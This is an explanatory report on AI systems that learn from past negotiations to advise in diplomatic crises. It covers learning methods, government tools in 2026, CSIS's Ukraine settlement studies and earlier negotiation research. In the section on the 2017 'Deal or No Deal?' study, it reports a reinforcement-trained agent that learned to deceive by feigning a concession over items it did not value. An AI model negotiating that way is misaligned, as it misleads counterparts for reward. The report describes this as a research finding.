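# AI systems that learn from past negotiations to advise in diplomatic crises, and their human oversight

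## What these systems are and who uses them

Negotiation support software helps people prepare for and conduct talks. The systems in this report learn from negotiation records, meaning anything that documents past talks, such as treaty texts, cables (the written reports that embassies send home), minutes, oral histories and databases of coded events. Some learn from simulated talks instead. They are usually called decision support because they inform or recommend while a person keeps the authority to decide. Most of the systems that foreign ministries use today do office work. The contested use is in crisis bargaining, which is negotiation between states when at least one may use force if talks fail, because time is short and a bad recommendation can help start a war.

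### What a diplomat decides, and where software could enter

*AI-Powered Diplomacy* (Slunkin, 2025), by the former diplomat Pavel Slunkin, opens with an invented crisis. In July 2028, Chinese naval forces blockade a Philippine supply ship near Second Thomas Shoal in the South China Sea, and Manila wants to invoke its defence treaty with the United States. The American secretary of state can offer something, perhaps a private arrangement over future supply runs, refuse to deal while the blockade lasts, threaten Beijing with the treaty, delay until he knows more, or ask a third government to mediate. He can also combine these. Beijing will read something into whatever he does, and even a day's silence may look like weakness or willingness to negotiate. Much of what he would most like to know, such as how far Beijing will go, is private information, meaning that only one side knows it.

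Slunkin's secretary of state also has "Morpheus", an imaginary platform that has learned from decades of regional incidents and alliance behaviour. Within minutes it combines open-source imagery, allied communications and classified reports into a risk assessment and a set of possible responses. It also flags that Chinese propaganda outlets have not yet reported the incident, so a quiet resolution is still possible. The secretary approves a statement that does not name China, and the ship is free by the time his plane lands. Because the scenario is fictional, this outcome is not evidence that such advice would work in a real crisis.

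Morpheus does two jobs. It finds and summarises records, such as what the treaty commits Washington to and what Beijing did in earlier blockades. It also generates options, including draft statements, possible compromises and the replies each might draw. Slunkin also imagines a third level of support, in which a system recommends a move. After thousands of simulated negotiations, a model might estimate that mentioning a 1963 treaty, together with joint oil-field development and a compromise on prisoners, raises the likelihood of a deal by 34 percent.

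The levels differ in how a person can check them. A diplomat who doubts a summary can read the original document, and one who doubts an option can discuss it with colleagues, although they won't discuss options that the software left out. To check the 34 percent figure, someone has to know how the model calculated it and whether its simulated negotiators behave like real ones, and there is little time for that in a crisis. The levels also overlap, since a ranked list of options is close to a recommendation.

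### How the software learns

In machine learning, a policy is the rule a system uses to choose a move in a given situation. (In this report, "foreign policy" always means a government's policy abroad.) The learning methods differ mainly in where that rule comes from.

Imitation learning trains a system to do what people did in the recorded cases. In an invented example, an archive holds records of 100 naval standoffs. The foreign minister called in a mediator in 70 of them and made a private offer in the other 30. A system trained on this archive will favour calling in a mediator in a similar standoff, giving that option a weight of about 70%. Nobody has to judge which cases went well, but the system will therefore copy both good and bad habits.

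Reinforcement learning requires designers to choose a reward, a number that measures how good an outcome was. The system tries moves and adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose them, towards those that lead to higher rewards. It looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T], over the T steps of a negotiation.

The reward values a designer chooses can determine what a program advises. A program might practise bargaining over a disputed strait against a simulated rival, scoring +1 for an agreement, −10 for a war and 0 for no result. If a threat brings agreement 95% of the time and war 5% of the time, its expected reward is 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45. A patient offer that brings agreement 40% of the time and never brings war has an expected reward of 0.40, so the program learns to threaten. If the designer sets war at −20 instead, the threat's expected reward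 falls to −0.05 and the program learns to make the offer.

Reinforcement learning usually takes far more trials than real diplomatic crises could provide, so the trials happen in simulators or games. One example is Cicero, the program Meta built to play the board game *Diplomacy*.

Offline reinforcement learning also uses a reward, but it learns only from a fixed set of past cases, with no new trials. In the earlier example of 100 standoffs, 21 of the 70 with a mediator might have ended without shots, compared with 18 of the 30 with a private offer. If a peaceful end earns 1 and anything else earns 0, mediation averages 0.3 and the private offer 0.6. The system will recommend the private offer, although most ministers chose mediation. This makes the method attractive for diplomacy, since in principle it can make better choices than the people in the archive did.

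A system can draw the wrong conclusions from this archive. Ministers may have saved mediators for the hardest standoffs, in which case the 0.3 reflects the difficulty of those cases rather than the mediators' effect. And if no minister in the archive issued a public ultimatum, it contains no evidence about how ultimatums turn out, but a carelessly designed system can still assign them a high value.

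Language models learn to predict the next piece of text by training on an enormous body of writing, which is enough to let them draft, translate and summarise. They can write a competent reply to a protest note about a seized trawler, in the right register. Developers usually refine these models afterwards with both imitation and reinforcement learning. The rewards in that stage typically come from people's ratings of answers, or from tasks with checkable results such as mathematics and code, rather than from diplomatic outcomes such as whether a ceasefire held.

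Retrieval-augmented generation gives a language model documents relevant to a question, without retraining the model. For example, when a diplomat asks what Manila and Beijing have agreed about supply runs, the software searches an archive for the closest passages and adds them to the model's prompt, and the model uses them to answer. The model doesn't learn anything about negotiating in the process. A tool that an official or a newspaper describes as "trained on" decades of diplomacy may therefore be an unchanged model connected to a searchable archive.

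### What governments use in 2026

The best-documented tool is a personal assistant that Vivian Balakrishnan, Singapore's foreign minister, assembled early in 2026 from open-source software. He runs it on a Raspberry Pi, a small and cheap computer. In *Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Speech at AI Engineer Singapore*, Balakrishnan (2026) explained that he built it because he was overloaded, visiting 12 countries that month and meeting hundreds of people. He feeds the assistant speeches and transcripts, particularly his own, and questions it over WhatsApp. It also writes first drafts of his speeches, and he says he has not dared to switch it off.

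Balakrishnan also published the design of this "second brain". He argues in *NanoClaw* that ordinary retrieval-augmented generation returns chunks of raw text. His software instead extracts single facts from each document and stores them in a graph, a database that records how entries relate to one another. It then compiles the facts into wiki pages that a person can read and correct. Whenever he sends a message, the software searches the graph by meaning and gives the relevant facts to Claude, Anthropic's language model, which answers. He describes the result as an agent that gets smarter over time. The store of facts grows, but nothing in the design retrains Claude.

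This is support at the first level and, because of the drafting, partly at the second. Balakrishnan does not describe asking the system which move to make, and he told his audience that "you cannot delegate accountability".

His two accounts of security do not quite match. In the speech, he said a hacker would get little beyond his phone number and foreign policy summaries he had curated, because he puts in only what is already public. The design page describes the contents as personal and "policy-sensitive", which is why he runs the search on his own machine. But the facts it finds still go over the internet to Claude as context, through a service he pays for by use. This hardly matters for a minister's published speeches, but it would matter a good deal for notes on a live negotiation.

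Commentators have drawn different lessons from the Singapore tool. A Bloomberg columnist wrote in Mint that no serious diplomat, including Balakrishnan, would bet on an AI system to negotiate an end to the war in Ukraine. Raja Mohan, in *AI is changing national security bureaucracy*, saw a gain for small states, because five people with good software might match the analysis and drafting of a mission of fifty. He also expected people to be more tempted to let such systems decide once the systems generate options and model responses to a crisis. That seems right, especially for small delegations, which have the fewest people free to check the output.

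The evidence on Russia is a statement by Kirill Dmitriev, President Putin's special representative for investment and economic cooperation, who told journalists on 27 November 2026 that AI helps in preparing for international negotiations. According to Prime's *ИИ помогает готовиться к международным переговорам, заявил Дмитриев* (2026), he said that one can load data into a neural network, ask what an agreement might look like, and then ask how to make the text reflect Russia's position more fully and with better arguments. He added that a person must always check the result. He was describing the second level, generating options, with the options deliberately tilted to one side.

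It is unclear how far Kirill Dmitriev uses AI in this way himself. UNN's *Putin's representative said he is discussing the details of a peace agreement* (2026) presented his remark as being about Ukraine, but the words it quotes do not mention Ukraine, and he named no model. The inference is easy to draw because Dmitriev is one of the Kremlin's main channels to the American envoys on the war. Gândul's *Emisarul de pace al lui Putin, Kirill Dmitriev, mizează pe inteligența artificială* was more careful, noting that he did not say whether he had used the tool in those talks.

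In 2021, Russia's foreign ministry planned to work with the Ivannikov Institute for System Programming on a system to analyse foreign-policy data. The official in charge declined to say which data it would cover, according to Lenta.ru's *Анализ российской внешней политики доверят искусственному интеллекту* (2021). The ministry had not yet produced a concept design or settled the funding.

The United States has by far the largest documented deployment. State Department staff wrote an average of 6,300 cables a day in 2023, according to *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work*, a page from the Technology Modernization Fund, the federal fund that paid $18.2 million towards the department's AI tools. The main tool is StateChat, an internal chatbot that can draw on sensitive but unclassified cables and official reports. The department announced in a playbook for other agencies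 that StateChat had more than 62,000 users by June 2026, at 98 percent of American posts.

The fund puts the time saved at about two hours a week per user, based on users' own reports. IBTimes UK's *US State Department Outlines AI Expansion Strategy in New Enterprise Playbook* (2026) notes that, in the department's own survey, users who saved no time complained mainly of poor answers and output that took longer to verify than doing the task by hand. These users were checking routine paperwork outside a crisis.

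StateChat works at the first level, and its drafting borders on the second. Some of the tools staff have built around it may go further. According to a version of the U.S. Department of State's *Department of State Generative AI Playbook* (2026) that its submitter compiled with ChatGPT, more than 120 projects run on the same platform, including crisis-management tools for "urgent and life-threatening situations". That phrase describes evacuating an embassy at least as well as bargaining with a hostile state, so it is weak evidence that the tools are used for bargaining.

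The State Department is also exploring agents, software that carries out several steps without a prompt for each. Amy Ritualo, its acting chief data and AI officer, said in April 2026 that agents might stress-test foreign policies, but people will make the decisions (FedScoop, *State Department eyes agentic AI for taking on 'high-volume workflows'*, 2026). Stress-testing belongs to the second level. Her main example of a job for agents was moving diplomats and their families between posts.

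Two American tools outside that platform come closer to negotiation itself. The Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training (ADST) claims to offer third-level advice, in the form of "actionable negotiation strategies" drawn from oral histories and published State Department documents, but ADST's *Negot[AI]tor* is still in testing. A simulator from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, works at the second level. It drafts settlements for Ukraine and scores how acceptable their terms would be to the main parties, according to UNIAN's *Моделі ШІ можуть допомогти Україні та РФ укласти мирну угоду*, which cites The Economist.

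The main public claim about China dates from 2018, when the South China Morning Post's *Artificial intelligence, immune to fear or favour, is helping to make China’s foreign policy* reported that several prototypes of a diplomatic system were in development. It also reported that the foreign ministry was already using an early one from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The newspaper relied on researchers who were involved in the projects or familiar with them. In a passage that Best Practice AI reproduces, they called the machine a strategic decision support system and stressed that humans would make the decisions. If the description is accurate, the system was meant for at least the second level. Because the article is eight years old, it is weak evidence about what the ministry uses now.

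Elsewhere the documented uses are modest. Slunkin describes a British Foreign Office tool that drafts replies to routine consular e-mails for officers to approve or edit, and an AI-generated spokesperson that Ukraine's foreign ministry uses for consular statements. Neither advises anyone on a negotiation. Britain is also working on AI to plan negotiation scenarios, according to WBGO's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?*. This would be second-level support. In late 2020, during Libya's peace process, UN staff canvassed thousands of Libyans through Remesh, a platform that collects and sorts opinions, according to Mint. This was first-level work that used new opinions rather than old records, but it was done during a real negotiation.

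As of late November 2026, none of the governments and institutes named here had publicly described a system that learned by reinforcement from real diplomatic records. The South China Morning Post compared diplomacy to board games, in which programs study earlier play or play against themselves, but this analogy does not establish how the Chinese ministry's machine learned. The closest system may be an AI adviser under development at the University of California, Berkeley. UNIAN describes it as trained only on US National Security Council documents from 1951 onwards, but does not give the training method.

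The lack of public reports is weak evidence that no ministry has such a system, since one could have it without anyone outside knowing. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) argues that states have strategic reasons to conceal which tasks, data and models they use, and that vendors have commercial reasons to say little. It concludes that the most consequential deployments are the least visible. As a result, there is no public track record of these tools' learned recommendations in real crises. Anyone who argues that such advice would work, or that it would fail, has to reason from games, simulations, historical data and studies of how people handle machine advice.

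People disagree about what to do with these tools. Some think a negotiator who can consult the whole record of past agreements will find better terms. Others think a system can learn to negotiate by optimising outcomes, as programs have done in games. A more cautious group would give machines limited tasks, such as checking a draft against earlier treaties, and leave every decision to people. Sceptics argue that learned advice fails in crisis bargaining because the most important facts are private and the opponent has reason to mislead. These groups disagree about what the record can teach and whether anyone can define diplomatic success as a reward for a system to optimise. They also interpret the evidence differently on how current models behave in simulated crises and whether a human reviewer with an hour to spare will catch bad advice.

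## The view that past agreements can guide present talks

The first argument for learning from past agreements is that there are too many for most negotiators to read and remember. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a Swedish database of wars and how they end, includes the full texts of hundreds of peace agreements. Few negotiators could read them all, and fewer would remember which ones combined a buffer zone with a trade deal. Software can search the whole collection in seconds, and it works just as well late at night, days into a crisis.

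Supporters also expect past negotiations to suggest trades that the current negotiators have missed. For example, two governments that have argued for months over who owns a strait may not have thought of leaving ownership open and sharing the fishing. Past cases can also change how a mediator runs the talks. WBGO reports that Mark Freeman, who directs the Institute for Integrated Transitions in Spain, has compared past conflicts and found that quick framework agreements and limited ceasefires often work out better than long talks on every issue. He thinks AI could speed up these quick agreements further.

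General-purpose language models are trained on relatively little diplomatic text, which is another reason to give them an archive of past diplomacy. Benjamin Jensen directs the Futures Lab at CSIS, which tests AI on questions of war and peace, partly with Pentagon funding. When his team asked a model about "deterrence in the Arctic", the answer treated deterrence as a police matter and included speculation about arresting Indigenous people for throwing snowballs. Jensen proposes training such systems on peace treaties and diplomatic cables.

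Small delegations stand to gain most, for the reason Raja Mohan gave, and many mediators are in the same position. *AI and the Future of Mediation*, by Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds, draws on a workshop with more than 45 mediators and technology experts, and describes mediation teams as often small and short of both time and secure analytical support. Speed matters to large diplomatic services too. Nathaniel Fick, the first US ambassador at large for cyberspace, joked that ChatGPT's briefings were "qualitatively close enough" to his staff's, according to fp21's *how ai could revolutionize diplomacy*. In ChinaTalk's *The Future of AI Diplomacy*, Garrett Berntsen argued that negotiators deserve the fastest and most accurate analysis available, and noted that people once doubted that data suited baseball too.

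### Two German experiments

*Diplomacy and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a research paper from the German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP), tried the idea on two real negotiations. In the first, in 1930 and 1931, Germany and Austria secretly planned a customs union. German diplomats expected France and Czechoslovakia to object, and they meant to present the union as a step towards European cooperation. A Viennese newspaper revealed the plan in March 1931. Then a banking crisis left Austria needing foreign loans, and France would help only if Austria agreed not to change its international status. The two governments dropped the project that September.

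The SWP researchers asked Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, to generate scenarios with its language model. The only input was a short summary of one instruction telling Berlin's ambassador in Paris to show "not a trace of a bad conscience". The model produced five continuations. One suggested that Germany wanted to keep Austria out of the customs union, which made no sense. Another hinted at including Czechoslovakia. The researchers thought a diplomat should have considered this option because it had played little part in Berlin's planning.

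However, the same paper describes a submission from February 1931 in which Gerhard Köpke, head of the German foreign ministry's political department, had already proposed admitting both France and Czechoslovakia as equal partners. The researchers could not establish why the ministry did not take this up. The model's training text may also have included accounts of how the plan failed. The experiment does show that software can produce a sensible option on request, but the ministry already had this option and did not use it.

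The second experiment used far more data. In 2019 Russia asked the UN General Assembly to begin work on a new cybercrime convention, which Germany and its allies opposed. Working with the German foreign ministry, the researchers built a model to predict which states might vote differently than they had on a related resolution a year earlier, and so would be worth lobbying. It learned from past votes on recurring, disputed human rights resolutions and from data on each state's type of government, economy, diplomatic capacity and memberships.

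The model listed 37 states. The researchers removed the United States, Canada and South Korea, which obviously would not change their vote, leaving 34. Of these, 21 (about 62%) changed their vote and 13 did not. Another 19 states that were not on the list also changed their vote, so the list included just over half of the 40 that did. Since 40 of the 193 members changed their vote, about 21% of names picked at random would have been correct.

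That helps in deciding whom to telephone first. The researchers also suggest that winning over the ten listed supporters of the resolution would have made its defeat feasible, but their own figures don't support this. The earlier vote was 94 to 59, so if all ten had switched from yes to no, the resolution would still have passed by 84 to 69.

The researchers conclude that such tools can only be as good as a ministry's data, and they call for a "foreign policy data strategy". Under this strategy, Germany would systematically collect data from its own diplomatic practice, equip units in the ministries and parliament to analyse them, and cooperate with friendly governments. It would also check whether each tool saves effort and produces insights of strategic value. This is sensible, but UN votes are unusually easy data to start with, because states cast them in public and in the same format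 every year. A ministry has no records of its past crises that are as well organised.

### What CSIS did with 333 peace agreements

CSIS's *Machine Learning Meets War Termination* is the most direct test of this view on a current war. Ian Reynolds and Benjamin Jensen published it in February 2025, as talks on Ukraine were getting under way. They used the full texts of 333 peace agreements from 1989 to 2018, which UCDP had compiled, and a second set of documents that they developed with Ukrainian researchers, made up of 79 articles from major news outlets about possible talks between Russia and Ukraine.

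They uploaded both sets to Donovan, Scale AI's data-analysis platform, and queried them with commercially available language models. They used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a retriever fetches the passages for each answer.

Reynolds and Jensen put the questions in a deliberate order, because they wanted the model to work from past settlements towards the present war. After checking that it could interpret the dataset, they took it through four steps:

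1. They asked what the historical agreements had in common. The answer included an agreed agenda and timetable, security guarantees, territorial integrity, monitoring, and economic and social provisions.
2. They asked for the main points of the news articles. The summary centred on territory, sanctions relief, and the conflict between Ukraine's interest in NATO and Russia's demand for neutrality.
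3. They asked what might block a deal, partly to guard against confirmation bias. The answer covered unequal power, Crimea, hardliners on the domestic front and mutual distrust.
4. They asked for three draft settlements of increasing ambition.

The minimal deal consisted of an immediate ceasefire and a Russian withdrawal. It included no security guarantees or outside monitoring and left the territorial claims unresolved. The moderate deal added a buffer zone, international monitors and a non-aggression pact. Ukraine would become neutral and recover only part of its land. The comprehensive deal kept everything in the first two and added Russian recognition of Ukraine's borders, accountability for war crimes, and a mutual defence pact between Ukraine and Russia.

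This pact would commit Ukraine to fight alongside the country that had invaded it. It is also hard to reconcile with the neutrality clause from the moderate deal. Reynolds and Jensen saw that the pact was unacceptable to Ukraine and its Western backers, so they asked for a version closer to Ukraine's interests. The new draft dropped the pact but had Ukraine stay "nonaligned" while remaining free to join NATO later, and they could not see how those two terms were compatible. Early drafts had also handled territory inconsistently until the researchers reworked the prompts.

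A less obvious problem with the minimal deal is that it asks Russia for an enormous concession, pulling its forces out of Ukraine, and offers nothing in return. According to CSIS's *What Could a Trump Peace Plan in Ukraine Look Like?*, published that October, experts thought a full withdrawal combined with accountability for war crimes was improbable in the near term. A draft can resemble a peace agreement in every clause even if one party would never sign it.

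Reynolds and Jensen were encouraged that the answers largely matched existing research on how wars end. This is good evidence that the system can summarise, but weaker evidence that it can find overlooked trades, since specialists already knew most of what it produced. The researchers don't report running the same prompts without the treaties, so it is unclear what the 333 texts added to the news articles and the model's general knowledge. They also don't name the agreements behind any clause, which a negotiator looking for a precedent would want to know.

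Reynolds and Jensen also concede that the drafts lacked detail on monitoring, verification and security guarantees, and they describe such technical details as the real challenge of the negotiations. This is the most disappointing result for the view that past agreements can guide present talks, because monitoring was one of the common features the model had found in the old agreements.

This may be partly because a retriever picks out passages that resemble the question. That works well for a question such as "How did earlier agreements verify a troop withdrawal?", because the relevant clauses will use similar words. It works much less well for "What do these agreements have in common?", because the answer is spread over all 333 texts and the model receives only the passages the retriever returns.

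One of the model's answers in the study was that peace agreements had increasingly emphasised human rights. Reynolds and Jensen note that research has found growing pessimism about such clauses in mediation since 2010, and they advise checking the model's historical claims against scholarship. They also want officials to record the sequence of prompts, add current intelligence and have experts vet every draft. They warn that without careful prompting, the drafts tend towards compromises that suit neither Washington nor Kyiv.

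### Scoring a settlement

The Futures Lab also built the settlement simulator mentioned earlier, the *Ukraine-Russia Peace Agreement Simulator*. It is part of a project that began under the Biden administration, with guidance from National Security Council officials, according to The Economist's *AI models could help negotiators secure peace deals*.

CSIS's *Strategic Headwinds* describes how researchers collected peace proposals published since January 2024 and, with AI assistance, reduced them to 20 items on territory, security, economics and justice. Under item 5, for example, Ukraine would renounce its ambition to join NATO, and under item 15, frozen Russian assets would pay for rebuilding Ukraine.

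Policy specialists and people close to the negotiations then gave the items two scores, each from 0 to 10, for four parties: Ukraine, Russia, the United States, and Europe (the EU and Britain together). Satisfaction measures how far an item meets a party's core interests, and negotiability measures how willing the party is to compromise on it.

Experts use such scales differently. One may never go above 7, while another scores everything two points higher than colleagues do. CSIS adjusts for this with a Bayesian item response model. Exam boards use models of this family to separate a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the questions, and here the aim is to separate a party's position from the habits of the person rating it. A simple version would be:

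score given = party's underlying position + rater's usual lean + random error

The model starts with rough assumptions about the parties' positions and the experts' leans, then revises them all together to fit the scores. If one expert scores everything two points too high, the model assigns most of that difference to the expert's lean, so it has little effect on the party's estimated position. But the model can't correct a mistake that all the experts share, so if they all misjudge what Moscow would accept, the final score will be wrong too.

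Each party also has a minimum acceptable level of satisfaction. CSIS bases this threshold on the party's walk-away value, which is what it expects to get if the talks produce no agreement. A party whose satisfaction falls below the threshold will probably leave. The user adds items to a draft and compares each party's satisfaction with its threshold. If a party falls short, an "Optimize Draft" button highlights items that could improve the draft and where several parties have room to compromise.

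A small example shows how this works. The item numbers in the table are real, but all the scores and thresholds are invented. The example uses a plain average of the scores because CSIS does not explain how the tool combines them.

| Satisfaction (invented) | Ukraine | Russia | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 5: Ukraine renounces NATO membership | 3 | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| Item 12: the West eases sanctions | 3 | 9 | 6 | 5 |
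| Item 8: limits on Ukraine's armed forces | 0 | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| Item 7: binding defence agreements between Ukraine and Western states | 9 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Walk-away threshold | 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Average, first draft (items 5, 12 and 8) | 2 | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Average, second draft (items 5, 12 and 7) | 5 | 7 | 6 | 6 |

In the first draft, Ukraine's average is (3 + 3 + 0) / 3 = 2, which is below its threshold of 4, so Ukraine walks out even though the other three parties are satisfied. Suppose the experts also gave item 7 a negotiability of 5 for Russia and more for everyone else. The optimiser might then highlight it as a replacement for item 8. The swap raises Ukraine's average to (3 + 3 + 9) / 3 = 5 and lowers Russia's to (9 + 9 + 3) / 3 = 7, which leaves all four parties above their thresholds.

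The answer depends heavily on those thresholds. If Russia expects to gain more by fighting on, and its true walk-away value is 8, it will reject the second draft as well. Russia knows that value better than any outside expert and has good reason to exaggerate it. Averages can also hide a red line. If accepting one clause would bring down a government, high scores on the other clauses won't make up for it.

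Jensen and Yasir Atalan used the experts' real ratings in CSIS's *Will Trump's Peace Plan for Ukraine Succeed?* and later reran the survey with a language model as the judge. The experts rated Ukraine's satisfaction with a cap on its forces close to zero. They rated using Ukraine's gas pipelines to supply Europe with Russian energy as highly negotiable and reasonably satisfying for all four parties.

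The gas clause came from recent proposals and experts' opinions about the present war, although it is the kind of trade that supporters of learning from precedent hope to find. The published method does not use old peace agreements to calculate the simulator's scores.

### Did CSIS train a model on past negotiations?

CSIS has since described its work in stronger terms. Its October 2025 article refers to "an AI model trained on historic peace negotiations", and the article on Trump's plan repeats the phrase. WBGO, paraphrasing Jensen, reported that the lab began by training a model on hundreds of peace treaties and news articles.

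The February 2025 study describes commercial models that drew on uploaded documents. It does not describe any training, which in machine learning means adjusting a model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. It mentions reinforcement learning from experts' feedback only as a possible refinement.

The October article also does not describe any retraining when it explains where its AI answers came from. CSIS prompted GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to play the national leaders and answer the survey, using information that came largely from news articles. The researchers asked each question 1,000 times and averaged the results. On the public evidence, CSIS did not retrain a model on past negotiations. It may have done so without publishing the details, but the loose use of "trained on" mentioned earlier is a more likely explanation.

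A diplomat can check advice more easily when the model uses retrieval than when it has been retrained, because she can ask which passages the model received and read them herself. Retraining spreads the documents' influence across a vast number of weights, which makes it very hard to trace a sentence back to a particular treaty.

The choice between retrieval and retraining also affects secrecy. A ministry can delete a sensitive document from a searchable archive, but it can't easily remove that document's influence from a retrained model. Atalan and colleagues found that worries about confidentiality were central to whether mediators would adopt AI, which is a good argument for retrieval.

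However, retrieval does not change a model's weights, so a model that leaned towards compromise or force before it received the treaties may well do so afterwards. Asking the same question 1,000 times does not solve this, because averaging the answers removes random variation but not consistent bias.

A treaty's text does not record whether the peace lasted, so retraining a model on treaty texts alone would mainly make it better at writing similar treaties. It wouldn't teach the model what works, and neither does retrieval. The phrase "trained on historic peace negotiations" can also give the false impression that a system has learned this.

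### Negot[AI]tor

Treaties record what the parties agreed to but little of how they reached agreement. To cover the bargaining, ADST's chatbot, Negot[AI]tor, uses ADST's archive of interviews with American diplomats, which ADST calls the world's largest collection of its kind, and *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the State Department's published series of historical documents. The chatbot is supposed to connect this material to a current problem and help the user anticipate the other side's response.

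Interviews could reveal the reasons behind negotiators' decisions, which the CSIS study lacked. A former ambassador might explain that he delayed a reply for two days so that his counterpart could win over a hostile parliament. No treaty would mention this, but hindsight could affect his account.

Negot[AI]tor won first place in a 2025 hackathon at the National Foreign Affairs Training Center, where American diplomats train. Kruchoski (2026), in *Leading from the Edge*, describes what seems to be the same event. Ten teams of diplomats had six hours to solve training problems with tools the department already owned. None needed a developer, and one team built "a historical diplomacy tool". If that was Negot[AI]tor, the first version was probably an existing language model with documents attached, since a team without developers is unlikely to retrain a model in six hours. ADST's description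 does not specify the method.

ADST is asking users for feedback while testing continues. Its staff demonstrated the bot at the AI+ Expo in Washington in May 2026 and reported that visitors praised it. They have not reported any test of whether its advice is accurate, or whether trainees do better with it than by reading the interviews.

Such a test would not be hard to arrange. ADST could choose an obscure past negotiation, remove every document that reveals how it ended, and ask both the bot and a group of trainees for advice. Retired diplomats could then grade the answers without knowing who wrote them. In the meantime, the safest use is education and training, which ADST emphasises, because a bad answer there does little harm.

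In WBGO's report, Andrew Reddie, who directs the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, raised a different concern about open archives. He said the United States publishes so much about itself that its adversaries have a significant advantage. Negot[AI]tor's sources are public, so China or Russia could build much the same tool and ask it how American negotiators tend to behave under pressure.

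## The view that negotiating skill can be learned by optimising outcomes

Some machine-learning researchers would train software on the results of past negotiations so that it learns which moves worked. A searchable archive can show a negotiator what earlier parties agreed to, but not which of their moves worked. Imitation learning copies negotiators' mistakes along with their good moves, so the software bargains roughly as well as the average negotiator in the record. Training on outcomes can favour the moves that worked, even if few negotiators made them.

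This approach had its best-known successes in chess and Go, where programs that practised against themselves beat the strongest human players. In those games one player's gain is the other's loss, and talking is useless. Negotiators can usually both gain from a deal, and either side can refuse one, so it was unclear whether the method would work for negotiation.

### Books, hats and balls

In an early study, *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues paid people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to divide a few books, hats and balls by typing messages to each other. Each player had private point values for the items, and the whole pile was always worth 10 points to each of them. A player who wanted hats and a player who wanted books could both do well, but if they failed to agree, both got nothing. The researchers collected 5,808 of these dialogues.

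The researchers first trained a small neural network to imitate the dialogues. It wrote fluent English but bargained badly because it compromised too readily. They then tried two ways of making it maximise its own score.

One was reinforcement learning through self-play, in which a copy of the network bargained with another copy. After each dialogue, the training program compared the learner's score with the average so far. It made the learner's messages more likely in future if the score was above average, and less likely if it was below. Only one copy learned, because when the researchers let both learn, the messages drifted away from human language. They also made one update on the human dialogues after every four reinforcement updates, to keep the learner's English intact.

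The other method was to plan ahead. Before sending a message, the system drafted ten candidates and simulated five complete continuations of the conversation for each. It then sent the candidate with the highest average score. Planning made the system less likely to accept a mediocre offer just because people in the data often accepted one at that point.

The combined system easily beat the network that only imitated, by 8.3 points to 4.2. Against people the results were more mixed. These averages count a failed negotiation as zero:

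| Version | Its score | Human partner's score | Talks that ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Imitation and self-play | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Imitation and planning ahead | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% |
| All three | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% |

Lewis and colleagues conclude that systems that pursue the goal also outperform imitators when negotiating with people. This holds for completed deals, where the system combining self-play with planning ahead averaged 8.0 points and the imitator 6.2. When failed talks are included, the combined system did no better than the imitator, and its human partners scored much lower than the imitator's. Only the version that planned ahead without self-play outscored the imitator overall.

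The researchers explain that people often preferred leaving with nothing to giving in to a stubborn opponent. The system tended to rephrase the same demand every turn, a tactic it had learned because it worked on the simulated partner it practised with. This is a serious problem for advice like Slunkin's imagined 34 percent, because the figure is wrong if the real government is quicker to walk out than the simulated one. In a crisis, failing to reach a deal may also be far worse than scoring zero points.

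The system also learned to deceive, although nobody had designed it to. In one dialogue, two hats were worth 5 points each to it, while the books and the ball were worth nothing. It first asked for everything except the ball. When its partner refused, it gave up the books as if this were a concession, took both hats and scored the maximum of 10 points. The system learned this trick because it led to higher scores. Imitation alone would rarely have produced it, since the people in the training data were generally honest.

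### Learning to haggle from recorded chats

Self-play needs a simulated opponent, and a system trained against a poor one learns bad tactics. Offline reinforcement learning avoids this by using only recorded cases. *CHAI* (Verma, Fu and colleagues, 2022) tried it on haggling over second-hand goods and flats. The data came from pairs of paid workers who had played buyer and seller for 6,682 adverts on the website Craigslist.

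Their chatbot, CHAI, plays the seller. Its reward is the sale price as a share of the list price, multiplied by 10, with a penalty of 20 if the talks end in a rejection. At each turn it goes through three steps:

1. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI that the researchers had trained further on the chats, writes five possible replies. The program separately draws five possible prices, each between 70% and 100% of the previous offer.
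2. A value function scores all 25 combinations of reply and price. The score is an estimate of the total reward the seller can expect after sending that message.
3. The program picks a combination at random, with much better odds for those that score highly.

Suppose a bicycle is listed at $200. A sale at $180 would earn a reward of 9 and a sale at $150 would earn 7.5. If asking for $180 leads to a sale 80% of the time and asking for $150 leads to one 95% of the time, the expected rewards are 0.80 × 9 − 0.20 × 20 = 3.2 and 0.95 × 7.5 − 0.05 × 20 ≈ 6.1. A good value function would therefore rank the lower price higher. (These percentages are invented.)

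The value function learns by working backwards from the way each chat ended. The basic rule is:

Q(s, a) ≈ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here, s is the conversation so far, a is the seller's reply, and Q(s, a) is the value of sending it. After the buyer answers, the conversation is s′, and a′ is any reply the seller could send next. The reward r is zero until the chat ends. The discount γ, which is at most 1, makes later rewards count slightly less. A reply is therefore worth roughly as much as the best position it leads to.

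The problem comes from "max", the instruction to take the best next reply. The value function has learned only from replies that people sent, and its estimates for any other reply can be wildly wrong. Taking the maximum selects the estimates that are too high, and the error then spreads to earlier turns. A system with live trials would send the overrated reply, lose the sale and correct its estimate. An offline system can't make that correction, so the untried ultimatum mentioned earlier can end up with a high value.

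CHAI guards against this by taking the maximum only over replies that its language model proposes, which resemble what people write. One version also adds a training penalty that lowers the values of replies in general and raises the values of those in the data. The system then recommends an unfamiliar reply only if the evidence for it is strong. This is sensible, but it weakens the original promise, because a system that avoids untried moves will rarely discover a new one, although it can choose better among familiar ones.

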